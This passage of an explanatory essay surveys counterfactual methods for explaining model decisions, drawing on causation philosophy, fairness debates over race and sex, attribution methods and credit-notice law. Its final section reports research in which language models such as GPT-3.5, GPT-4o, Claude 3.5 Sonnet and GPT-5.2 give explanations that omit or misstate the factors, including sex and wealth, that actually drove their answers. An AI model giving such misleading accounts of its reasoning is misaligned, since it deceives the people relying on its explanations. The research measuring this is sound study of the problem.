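| RLACE, another linear method | Erased | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Switched | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM, which uses a nonlinear classifier | Switched | 0.89 | 0.40 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes the activations across each classifier's boundary instead of flattening them onto it. With most settings, it made BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time. The nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep in earlier layers, but no method was reliable in every layer.

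Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure scores badly because it tries to remove a concept entirely. A sentence about "boys" provides an example of a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so the problem of absence also arises inside the network. This makes erasure's completeness scores hard to interpret, because the classifiers behind them were trained only on activations from real sentences. If a classifier's output isn't 50–50, some information about number may have survived, or the classifier may only be responding to an unfamiliar input. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.

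### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

Switching a concept from one value to another doesn't require a state in which the concept is absent, but researchers still have to find which part of the model's state to switch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this from pairs of inputs. It copies part of the model's state from the run on the second input into the run on the first, and adjusts which part it copies until the output follows the second input. Researchers have often taken a larger change in output as better evidence that they have found the concept.

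Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) question this in *Whose Effect Is It?*, because copying only the learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. In their example, a state has two numbers, and the output rises by the same amount as either number. The second run's state differs from the first only in its first number, which is higher by 1, so copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Copying only the part along a direction that leans 22.5 degrees towards the second number raises the first number by about 0.854 and the second by about 0.354, so the output rises by about 1.207.

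The second number moved even though it was the same in both runs. Copying the remaining part of the state would move it back and lower the output by 0.207. If a state is split into perpendicular parts, their effects approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have an opposite effect. If the output depended on the second number alone, copying the whole state would not change the output, but copying only the part along the direction halfway between the two would still raise it by 0.5.

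DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows, so it tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS produced a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, typically 1.6 to 3 times as large. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect was typically within 3% of that target. The excess therefore comes mostly from the training objective.

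The gap can be much larger inside the network. In one model reading a film review, copying the whole state at the word "cherished" produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while the learned direction produced 86%. Across six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. A good part of the excess came from changes in attention, because a learned direction can increase later words' attention to the altered location even where copying the whole state would not.

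Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting any learned effect alongside the effect of copying the whole state. If copying the whole state has no effect at some location, a learned effect there is not evidence that the network uses that location. This comparison checks the size of an effect, but not whether the learned direction represents the right concept. Copying the whole state also transfers every difference between the two inputs. If one sentence has "senators" and the other has "minister", the noun changes along with its number. When the researchers used pairs that differed only in number, DAS still had a larger effect than copying the whole state, so the change of noun did not cause the excess.

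### Race and sex as social categories

All these methods assume that the concept could in principle change while everything else stays the same. This is reasonable for the quality of a lobster, but some legal scholars and philosophers think it is a mistake for race and sex, the concepts people most want to test.

The ordinary legal question about discrimination seems to be counterfactual. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a US court asking whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and all else had been equal. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong because it treats race as a treatment that could be given to one of two otherwise identical people. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, calling an act discriminatory both describes and judges it, so detecting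 discrimination requires an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair given what they are.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) criticize modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism, so an analyst can change one and leave the others as they were. Their main example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, when 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. The usual causal graph has one arrow from sex to admission and another that goes through the choice of department. The first is supposed to capture discrimination, and an analyst measures it by switching the applicant's sex and keeping the department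 fixed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the link between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, not an effect of some separate trait. They compare it to a causal graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Mass on Sunday". According to modularity, every Catholic could attend a Jewish service on Saturday instead, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so changing it for everyone would change the category.

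They also ask why discrimination by sex is a special kind of wrong. Imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This may be irrational or unkind, but earlobes have no wider social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them differently in many other ways, rejecting them would be a different kind of act. A model that treats sex as only a physical trait leaves out the social facts that make discrimination by sex a special kind of wrong.

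*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reviews work in philosophy and social science and similarly concludes that social categories often may not allow this kind of manipulation at all. One response is to use backtracking counterfactuals, which do not assume modularity, as *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) does. In the sprinkler example, an intervention turns the sprinkler off and leaves the season alone. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the causal laws intact and changes the earlier conditions instead, so if the sprinkler had been off, the season might have been different too. If an applicant were of another sex, much of her history could then differ, and somebody has to decide which histories are plausible.

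### What changing a name measures

A more practical reply is that nobody needs to change a person's race or sex, because an employer sees only signs of it. In an audit study, researchers send out job applications identical except for a sign such as the applicant's name, and compare the responses. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), many regard these studies as a gold standard for detecting discrimination.

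Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such a change is possible in an individual case. They point out that a researcher can easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass, and see what happens. They object to treating the result as the effect of religion separated from everything that makes up the religion. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the main view in causal research is that the effect of race is the effect of perceived race, which is often equated with discrimination. They note that courts may then accept or reject discrimination claims based on such studies.

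When a computer program's only input is a form, an analyst can replace "Sara" with "Dan", leave the rest of the form unchanged, and run the program again to find the exact effect of that edit. If the decision changes, the name made the difference. This conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of what sex is.

But names also suggest age, class and religion, so a program might respond to "Nia" for reasons other than race. Testing many names that share one signal and differ in the others would help. The edited form may also be unusual. If "Dan" still lists a scholarship for women, the program may never have seen that combination in training, which is the out-of-distribution problem again.

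A zero effect is harder to interpret than a large one. Suppose a hiring program ignores names but deducts 8 points for a career break, and far more women than men have taken one to look after children. Changing the name on a woman's form would not change her score. Also removing the break, on the assumption that she would not have taken it as a man, would raise her score by 8 points. If she asked whether she was rejected because of her sex, the answer could therefore be "no" based on the first test and "yes" based on the second. Both answers would be correct about the program, but only the second depends on a claim about how her life would have gone as a man.

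## Is "it would have been different without it" what people mean by a reason?

The woman who asked whether a program had rejected her because of her sex could get a "no" from one test and a "yes" from the other. The tests changed different things, but in both, "because" meant that the result would have been different otherwise. There is good evidence that people often use the word this way. But they also give reasons whose removal would have changed nothing, and when removing either of two facts would have the same effect, they may call only one of them the reason.

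### Causes as differences from what would have happened

In the 18th century, David Hume defined a cause in two ways. Under the first definition, a cause is something regularly followed by effects of the same kind. Under the second, it is something without which the effect would never have existed. Most later philosophers developed the first definition. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, argued that this definition makes it hard to tell a cause from a by-product. For example, a falling barometer regularly comes before a storm, but low air pressure causes both, and holding the needle still would not prevent the storm.

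He therefore built on the second definition. If two events c and e both happened, e depends causally on c when

had c not happened, e would not have happened

To judge such a statement, we consider the possible worlds in which c does not happen and ask what happens in the ones most similar to ours. Similarity depends on both particular facts and laws of nature, and a world that slightly breaks our laws may still count as close if its history otherwise matches ours for long enough. Lewis accepted that similarity is vague and that causation is therefore vague too. With a computer program, most of this vagueness disappears because the analyst can change an input and run the program again, but some remains in the choice of a baseline.

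In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward (2003) applied a similar idea to explanation. Woodward argued that an explanation should answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by showing how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors it mentions. These questions can be about changing a feature's value as well as removing the feature. For example, a gradient approximately answers the question "What if her income had been £1 higher?"

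*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2019) reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about everyday explanations. Bjøru and colleagues rely on this review when they say that people understand explanations causally. Miller also found that explanations are contrastive (people ask why one thing happened rather than another) and selective (people expect one or two causes instead of the full list). Contrastiveness favours removal over gradients, since a removal effect compares the actual case with a stated alternative. Selectivity is harder to satisfy, because a list of removal effects does not show which ones are worth mentioning.

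### Imagining the collision away

In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (2021), Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues tested whether people judge causes by imagining their absence. They made 18 short films in which ball A hits ball B, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. One group of 41 people rated how sure they were about whether B would have gone through if A had not been there. Another 41 rated how much A had caused B to go through or prevented it from doing so. The surer the first group was that the result would have been different without A, the more the second group judged that A had caused or prevented it. Across the 18 films, the two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96.

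The films also differed in what visibly happened, so people might have judged from the collisions alone. In the next experiment, 82 people watched pairs of films in which the balls moved identically. In one pair, a brick either blocked the path that B would have taken without A or stood out of the way. In another, a teleport that would have carried B to the gate was either on or off. Causal judgements differed greatly within such pairs. The balls' movements can't explain this difference, so people must have been considering what would have happened without the collision.

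These experiments had a single candidate cause and asked about balls, not decisions. Other studies that Gerstenberg and colleagues review reached different conclusions. In one, a toy train knocks down a house of cards. People gave the person's action a higher causal rating if the cards would otherwise have stayed up, and it made no difference whether the person had pushed the train or only opened a gate for it. But an earlier series of experiments, with adults and children from different cultures, found that a plausible mechanism mattered much more than evidence of dependence. In a third group of studies, people named events that were necessary for an outcome when asked how it could have been undone, but events that were sufficient for it when asked what caused it.

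### When a real cause makes no difference

Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if either one of them had not thrown, yet it seems absurd to say that neither broke it. This is called overdetermination, and it is the same problem that arose when removing one feature at a time from max(a, b). In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. Only Suzy broke the bottle in this case, but it would still have broken without her throw.

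According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically. In *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004), he conceded that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. On his later view, a cause is something whose alteration would have altered the effect. For example, if the rock Suzy threw at a bottle had struck a little lower, the bottle would have shattered differently.

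Gerstenberg and colleagues use both ideas in their model of how people judge causes. One test removes a ball and asks whether the target would still have gone through the gate. Another shifts the ball's starting position very slightly and asks whether anything about the outcome changes, including exactly where and when it happened. A third removes the other ball and asks whether this one would then have decided the outcome. The model gives these probabilities for films with two candidate causes:

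| Situation | Ball | Removing it changes the result | Nudging it changes the details | It would have decided the result alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls needed | A | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Either ball enough | A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| A arrives before B | A | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |
| A arrives before B | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is all zeros because the model excludes any ball whose removal would leave even the details unchanged. In an experiment with two candidate causes, people's judgements reflected several of these aspects. The model also fitted their judgements better than another model that used only features of what actually happened.

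The first two tests look much like the removal effect and the gradient, so people seem to care about both. But the nudge test works for billiard balls because a collision has many details that a nudge can change. A classifier's output is one number, and a loan decision has only two values. At the bank that lends to anyone with either a job or savings, an applicant with both has a removal effect of zero and a gradient of zero for each, and the decision has no other details that either could change.

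### Holding the other factors at chosen values

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a different repair, a test that lets the analyst set other factors to chosen values and then check whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause. For example, Suzy's throw did not make a difference as things were, but it would have if Billy had missed.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) applies a version of this to classifiers. A feature's value counts as an actual cause of an output if the other features can be set so that the output stays the same with this value and changes with a different one. If the definition is applied to a group of features, no smaller group within it may pass the test. A value is a "but-for" cause, a term from law, if changing it alone changes the output.

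They illustrate the definitions with a model that returns 1 when

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

Suppose x₁ is a job, x₂ is savings and x₃ is a guarantor. An applicant with all three has a total of 0.6, so the bank approves her. Without the job, her total would be 0.2 and the bank would reject her, so the job is a but-for cause. Without the savings, her total would be 0.5, which is still enough. But if the guarantor is first set to 0, removing the savings lowers her total from 0.5 to 0.4, which is too low. The savings are therefore an actual cause too, and by the same reasoning so is the guarantor.

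This fits the intuition about the rocks, but the test is easy to pass. If the analyst may choose any values for the other features, a feature passes whenever it could tip some applicant's case towards the same decision. Passing therefore shows little more than that the model uses the feature somewhere, and an applicant wants to know much more than that about her own case.

Preemption shows another limit. Suppose a program approves anyone with a guarantor and checks savings only if there is no guarantor. An applicant has both, so the program never checks her savings. A program that checks both and accepts either would give the same outputs, so changing only the inputs cannot distinguish the two programs. The analyst needs a variable inside the program for whether it checked the savings. If the analyst holds that variable at its actual value, "no", and removes the guarantor, the program refuses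 the applicant, so the guarantor is a cause. Removing the savings changes nothing, provided the analyst holds other variables fixed only at their actual values.

Allowing only actual values therefore gives the right answer about the guarantor. But under the same restriction, neither rock counts as a cause by itself, because Billy did throw his. Gerstenberg and colleagues note that it has been hard to find a definition that matches people's intuitions across many cases.

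### The boulder and the hiker

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that neural networks have both of these problems and a third. The third is that each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last event depending on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but it does not follow that the hiker would have died without the boulder.

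Lewis argued in 1973 that c causes e whenever a chain of dependences leads from c to e. On that view the boulder is a cause of the hiker's survival, which few people would say. A loan program could work in the same way. An unusual payment flags an applicant's file, the flag triggers a closer check, and the check clears her. She got the loan because of the check, and the check happened because of the flag, but she would have got the loan without the flag.

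Halpern gave conditions under which dependence passes along a chain from A through B to C. One set requires that, for each value of B, some value of A can bring it about, and that every path from A to C goes through B. Mueller thinks this will rarely hold in a neural network, where many neurons act on B at once and many paths go around it. The exception is a bottleneck that all the information must pass through, such as the complete list of activations at the end of a layer. Chains through such a list are reliable, but people usually can't interpret it, so it doesn't make a good explanation.

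The practical drawback appears in Pythia 70M, a small language model, when it continues numbered lists. An earlier study looked for the components that affect the predicted number and found one in the fourth layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with that component's activation as the outcome instead of the model's prediction. He found components that detect particular numbers, then ones that detect lists of numbers in any order, then ones that detect increasing lists. He also found components that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts. A search that follows every local dependence will find many components of this last kind.

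Redundancy also makes removal tests miss causes. Suppose two neurons can each raise a third neuron's activation almost to its maximum. Removing either one alone barely changes the third, so a search that tests them individually will discard both. Researchers have removed large parts of trained networks with little loss of performance, which suggests that networks contain a lot of redundancy. They have also found preemption, where "backup" attention heads take over when another head stops working. A search will find the first head, but will find the backup only after the first has been removed.

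Simultaneous overdetermination is less certain. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and Mueller expected that the effects of parallel causes usually add up, so that each can be measured. He recommends switching inactive components on as well as switching active ones off. In the example of the two neurons, switching on either one when both are inactive would reveal its effect. He still considers the counterfactual theory the most useful one for neural networks, because researchers can intervene on any part of them. But they should not conclude that a component played no part just because removing it changed nothing.

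### Equal effects, unequal reasons

Even where removal works perfectly, people do not give equal weight to everything that made a difference. Lewis noticed that we often pick out one cause as "the" cause because it is abnormal, or because someone could have controlled it, but he set this habit aside as a separate matter. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) studied it in *Cause and Norm*. In one of their examples, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both do, people tend to say that the red wire caused the short circuit, although removing either wire would have prevented it.

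Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*, turned this into a formula. Let p measure how normal the candidate cause is, treated as a probability. Then

causal strength = (1 − p) × N + p × S

N is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without the candidate and 0 if it would have happened anyway. S is the probability of the outcome when the candidate is present and everything else has its normal probability.

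Suppose a program refuses applicants who both rent their home and have been bankrupt. Suppose also that 60% of applicants rent, 2% have been bankrupt, and the two are unrelated. For an applicant with both, changing either fact would reverse the decision, so N is 1 for both. The strength of the bankruptcy is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.992, and the strength of renting is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.412. The formula predicts that people will name the bankruptcy.

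The prediction reverses if the program refuses anyone who rents or has been bankrupt. For an applicant with both, N is now 0 and S is 1, so the strength equals p, which is 0.60 for renting and 0.02 for the bankruptcy. Icard and colleagues found this reversal in people's judgements too. When either of two causes would have been enough, people give less credit to the abnormal one.

These percentages describe the applicants, so experiments on the program alone cannot reveal them. An explanation that matches how people talk about causes therefore needs information from outside the model. The removal effects are still correct, because both facts mattered equally to the refusal under the first rule. Someone checking whether the program is unfair to tenants should be told about the renting, however ordinary it is.

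### Necessary or sufficient

At the bank that requires both a job and savings, an approved applicant's job was necessary but not sufficient. At the bank that accepts either, an applicant with both would have been approved without the job, so it was sufficient but not necessary. In ordinary speech, the job could count as a reason for the approval in both cases, but a removal effect measures only whether it was necessary.

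Mothilal and colleagues think a good explanation should have both necessity and sufficiency, and they define a measure of each. Necessity is how often changing the feature, with everything else fixed, changes the decision. Sufficiency is how often the decision stays the same when the feature keeps its value and everything else varies. They argue that smallest-change explanations mainly find necessary features, while LIME and SHAP tend to favor sufficient ones.

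Suppose a model approves a loan when the score 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and an applicant has 1 for both features. LIME and SHAP give x₁ much more importance because its coefficient is 4.5 times as large. But both features are necessary for the approval, since her score is only 0.55 and setting either one to 0 would bring it below 0.5.

They then tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, using 200 cases from each of three datasets on income and credit. To measure necessity, they let two search methods change only one top-ranked feature and counted the different inputs the methods found that reversed the decision. To measure sufficiency, they fixed that feature and let the methods change all the others.

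On German credit data with 20 features, each of the top three features had a necessity below 50%, often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed the decision almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on both this data and the income data. The third dataset, from a lending company, included the company's own grade for each loan, which summarises several other facts. Changing LIME's top feature, usually this grade, almost always produced at least one reversal, but even the grade had a sufficiency below 20%.

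Some of these results are less damaging than they look. A search that may change 17 features will naturally succeed more often than one that may change only one. The researchers also asked for up to eight different reversals per case. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so when eight are requested it can't score above 12.5%, even if it decides every case. And in a model with 20 features, it would be surprising if any single one guaranteed the result. The comparison does show that a high rank from LIME or SHAP does not guarantee that changing the feature would change the decision.

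The methods disagreed most on a hospital dataset with more than 200 features, where the model predicts whether to admit a patient. The top-ranked features were information from triage (the first assessment on arrival) for a smallest-change method, the patient's main complaint for LIME, and demographic facts such as age or sex for SHAP. Doctors who each saw a different list could form quite different ideas of the model.

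### Can people predict the next decision?

People may find an explanation convincing without learning anything from it. Bjøru and colleagues warn that explanations may seem easier to understand when they match people's expectations. A stricter test is whether someone who has read the explanation can predict what the system will do next.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested counterfactual explanations on 127 volunteers, using a simple system that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Some volunteers read counterfactual explanations, which described how a different fact would have changed the decision. Others read causal explanations, which stated the facts behind it, and a control group got no explanation. Counterfactual explanations made people's predictions more accurate than no explanation did, but no more accurate than causal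 ones. People still found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones and trusted them more.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five kinds of explanation for models that classify text and tables. In one test, people predicted the model's output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input. This second task comes close to judging what would have happened if something had been different. Few methods clearly helped. LIME improved predictions for tables, and a method that compares each input with similar known cases helped with altered inputs. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they benefited from them.

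Neither study directly compared gradients with removal effects, so they don't show which people understand better. They do suggest that a counterfactual sentence can help people, but that its popularity is poor evidence that it helps more than the alternatives.

### What a lender has to say

American and European law differ on what counts as a reason for refusing credit. In the United States, lenders must notify rejected applicants of the principal reasons for the refusal. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, these notices make lending more transparent and help protect applicants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the rule in an official commentary.

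For lenders that use a scoring system, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* accepts two ways of finding the reasons, and any other method with substantially similar results. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Or it can use the average for all applicants. The two can give different answers, as in this invented scorecard with a pass mark of 70:

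| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 34 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Payment history | 30 | 31 | 36 |
| Total | 55 | 71 | 82 |

Her main reason is length of residence under the first method, where she is 10 points short, and income under the second, where she is 14 points short. In a scorecard that adds up points, each shortfall is a removal effect with the average as the baseline. Either is an acceptable principal reason, but fixing only one would not have got her the loan, since raising her residence score to 15 would give her only 65 points and raising her income score to 34 would give her 69.

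Comparing applicants with an average also resembles how people pick out abnormal causes. If most applicants have a low score for the same factor, that factor will rarely appear in a notice, however many points they lose on it.

The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* doesn't require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice may list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. But it must name the factors the system scored, even when their connection with repaying a loan is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The current edition took effect on 21 July 2026, and both averaging methods remain acceptable.

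European law has moved closer to the counterfactual question. The main ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

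The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court allowed this kind of explanation but did not require it. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

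A gradient alone would not provide this, since it does not show where the decision would flip. Removal effects and smallest-change explanations both could, and the ruling does not specify which to use. A court can also check such a statement in a case like this one. If the firm says a different address would have led to approval, the court can have the firm rerun the assessment with that address. If the firm says trade secrets prevent an explanation, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

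The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Commission has proposed to amend in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes would weaken workers' data protection rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). On 23 November 2026 the changes were still proposals. The member states had agreed their position in October, but the final negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

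Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticised both kinds of legal explanation in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Each kind names just a few features, and they argue that this is useful only under assumptions that often fail. A change in a feature has to correspond to something the applicant can do. If she takes a better-paid job to raise her income, for instance, her time with her current employer drops to zero, which may count against her. The model also has to stay the same until she applies again. And the lender needs a way to compare an extra £5,000 of income with two more years at the same address, but the spread of these features in the training data doesn't show which is easier for her.

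They also see a problem with the lender's power. When several explanations are correct, as with the scorecard, the lender decides which one the applicant hears, and it may have its own reasons for the choice. To choose well for her, it would have to know much more about her life, which is hard to reconcile with respecting her autonomy. Telling her more about the model would leave more of the choice to her, but lenders usually want to keep their models secret.

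## Testing the reasons that language models give for their own answers

A lender that used a language model to assess applications could ask the model for its reasons and pass them on to the applicant. The reasons would be in ordinary words and name concepts such as income or age. But a language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation can sound plausible without accurately describing how the model reached its decision.

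Many language models run on their owners' computers and return only text, so outsiders can't compute gradients. But anyone can change a factor in the question and ask again. If a model says it rejected an applicant because she had changed jobs too often, a researcher can edit the application to show a steadier career and see whether the answer changes. The researcher can also change the applicant's sex, which the explanation didn't mention. Because this method needs only the model's text output, asking whether the answer would change without a given factor became the usual way to test models' explanations of their own answers.

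Turpin and colleagues gave early evidence in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that models' explanations can hide the biases behind their answers. In one task, a question asked which of two people fitted a description and supplied weak evidence for either choice. Models sometimes picked the person who matched a stereotype and then cited the weak evidence as the reason. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy tested other kinds of explanation, such as counterfactuals and lists of important words that the models wrote themselves. Whether these were faithful depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task.

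### Concepts cited and concepts that matter

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. Across 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose B 30% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never sex.

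To extend this test to every concept in a question, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept:

effect of C = average, over other values of C, of KL(answers after the change, answers before it)

citation rate of C = share of explanations that name C as an influence

KL is the divergence used earlier to measure how far a patched model's predictions had moved. For the swap of sexes, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, while the citation rate is 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the divergence and the citation rate across the concepts in a question. Since only one concept changes at a time, the score compares citations with direct effects.

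They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes, adapted from Turpin and colleagues' task, and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o listed the concepts and edited the questions, so the edited questions have the usual faults of counterfactuals written by language models. The table gives the average scores, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
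|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which of them was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's tasks. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 and a citation rate of 0, while their tasks had an effect of 0.03 and a citation rate of 1.

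Matton and colleagues think that safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people by social group, and that its explanations hid this. GPT-3.5's explanations hid such avoidance less often, but they more often hid an actual social bias. Its omissions could therefore do the most harm, even though it had the best score.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained its answers to a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, it never cited her mental state on arrival, although no other concept had a larger effect on its answers (0.32). It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

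Low scores may also occur because the method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a diagnosis is overdetermined because two symptoms each point to it, removing one may not change the answer, and an explanation that cites both will look unfaithful.

### Mentioning what mattered, or helping someone predict

Two papers from 2026 set different standards for a faithful explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) requires an explanation to mention a factor exactly when that factor changed the decision. In the paper's example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful, but if the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, it answers that Jordan wants to take the credit. Because the added word changed the answer, the model's explanation of its second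 answer should mention that word.

The score is the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether the addition changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose an addition changes the decision in 100 cases and doesn't change it in another 100. A model that mentions the addition in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second scores 0.6, while a model that mentions it in all 200 gets no credit.

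Cheah and colleagues used this standard to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their decision. On new examples, the correlation between these answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.537 for Llama, and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But the models' free-form explanations still tended to leave the word out. When the researchers instead rewarded explanations that mentioned the word if and only if it had mattered, the explanation scores reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

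They also tested hints such as a teacher's opinion about the right answer. For these, the paper prints the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, so one of the pairs may be an error. Some of what Llama learned from random words carried over to hints, with a score of 0.178, but this did not happen with Qwen.

Despite all these gains, a trained model's explanations may partly describe what used to influence it. The researchers recorded which additions affected the models' decisions before training and did not measure how much those decisions changed afterwards.

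Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. They object to changing one concept at a time because this misses the ways in which concepts interact, and to inserting random words because the resulting texts are often unnatural. Their related questions come from real records that differ in at most two features, such as two heart patients of different ages. An observer sees the model's first answer and predicts the second, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

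gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as observers and tried to predict the tested models' answers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11% to 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

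Much of the gain does not seem to require special knowledge of the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Across the five model families, these substitutes produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so they probably contain some self-knowledge.

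An explanation can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. The bank lends to anyone with a job or savings, and the model approves an applicant who has a job. Researchers add savings to her form, and the model approves her again, explaining that either a job or savings is enough and that she has both. An observer can use this explanation to predict the decision for every combination of the two facts, so it passes the prediction test perfectly. It fails the mention test because it mentions savings, which did not change the decision.

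At the bank that requires both a job and savings, adding savings would turn a refusal into an approval for an applicant who has a job. The explanation "She has savings" would then pass the mention test, but it could lead an observer to expect the bank to lend to people who have savings but no job. An applicant asking about one fact in her own case needs the mention test, while someone who has to predict the model's future decisions needs the second test.

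### Editing the steps before the answer

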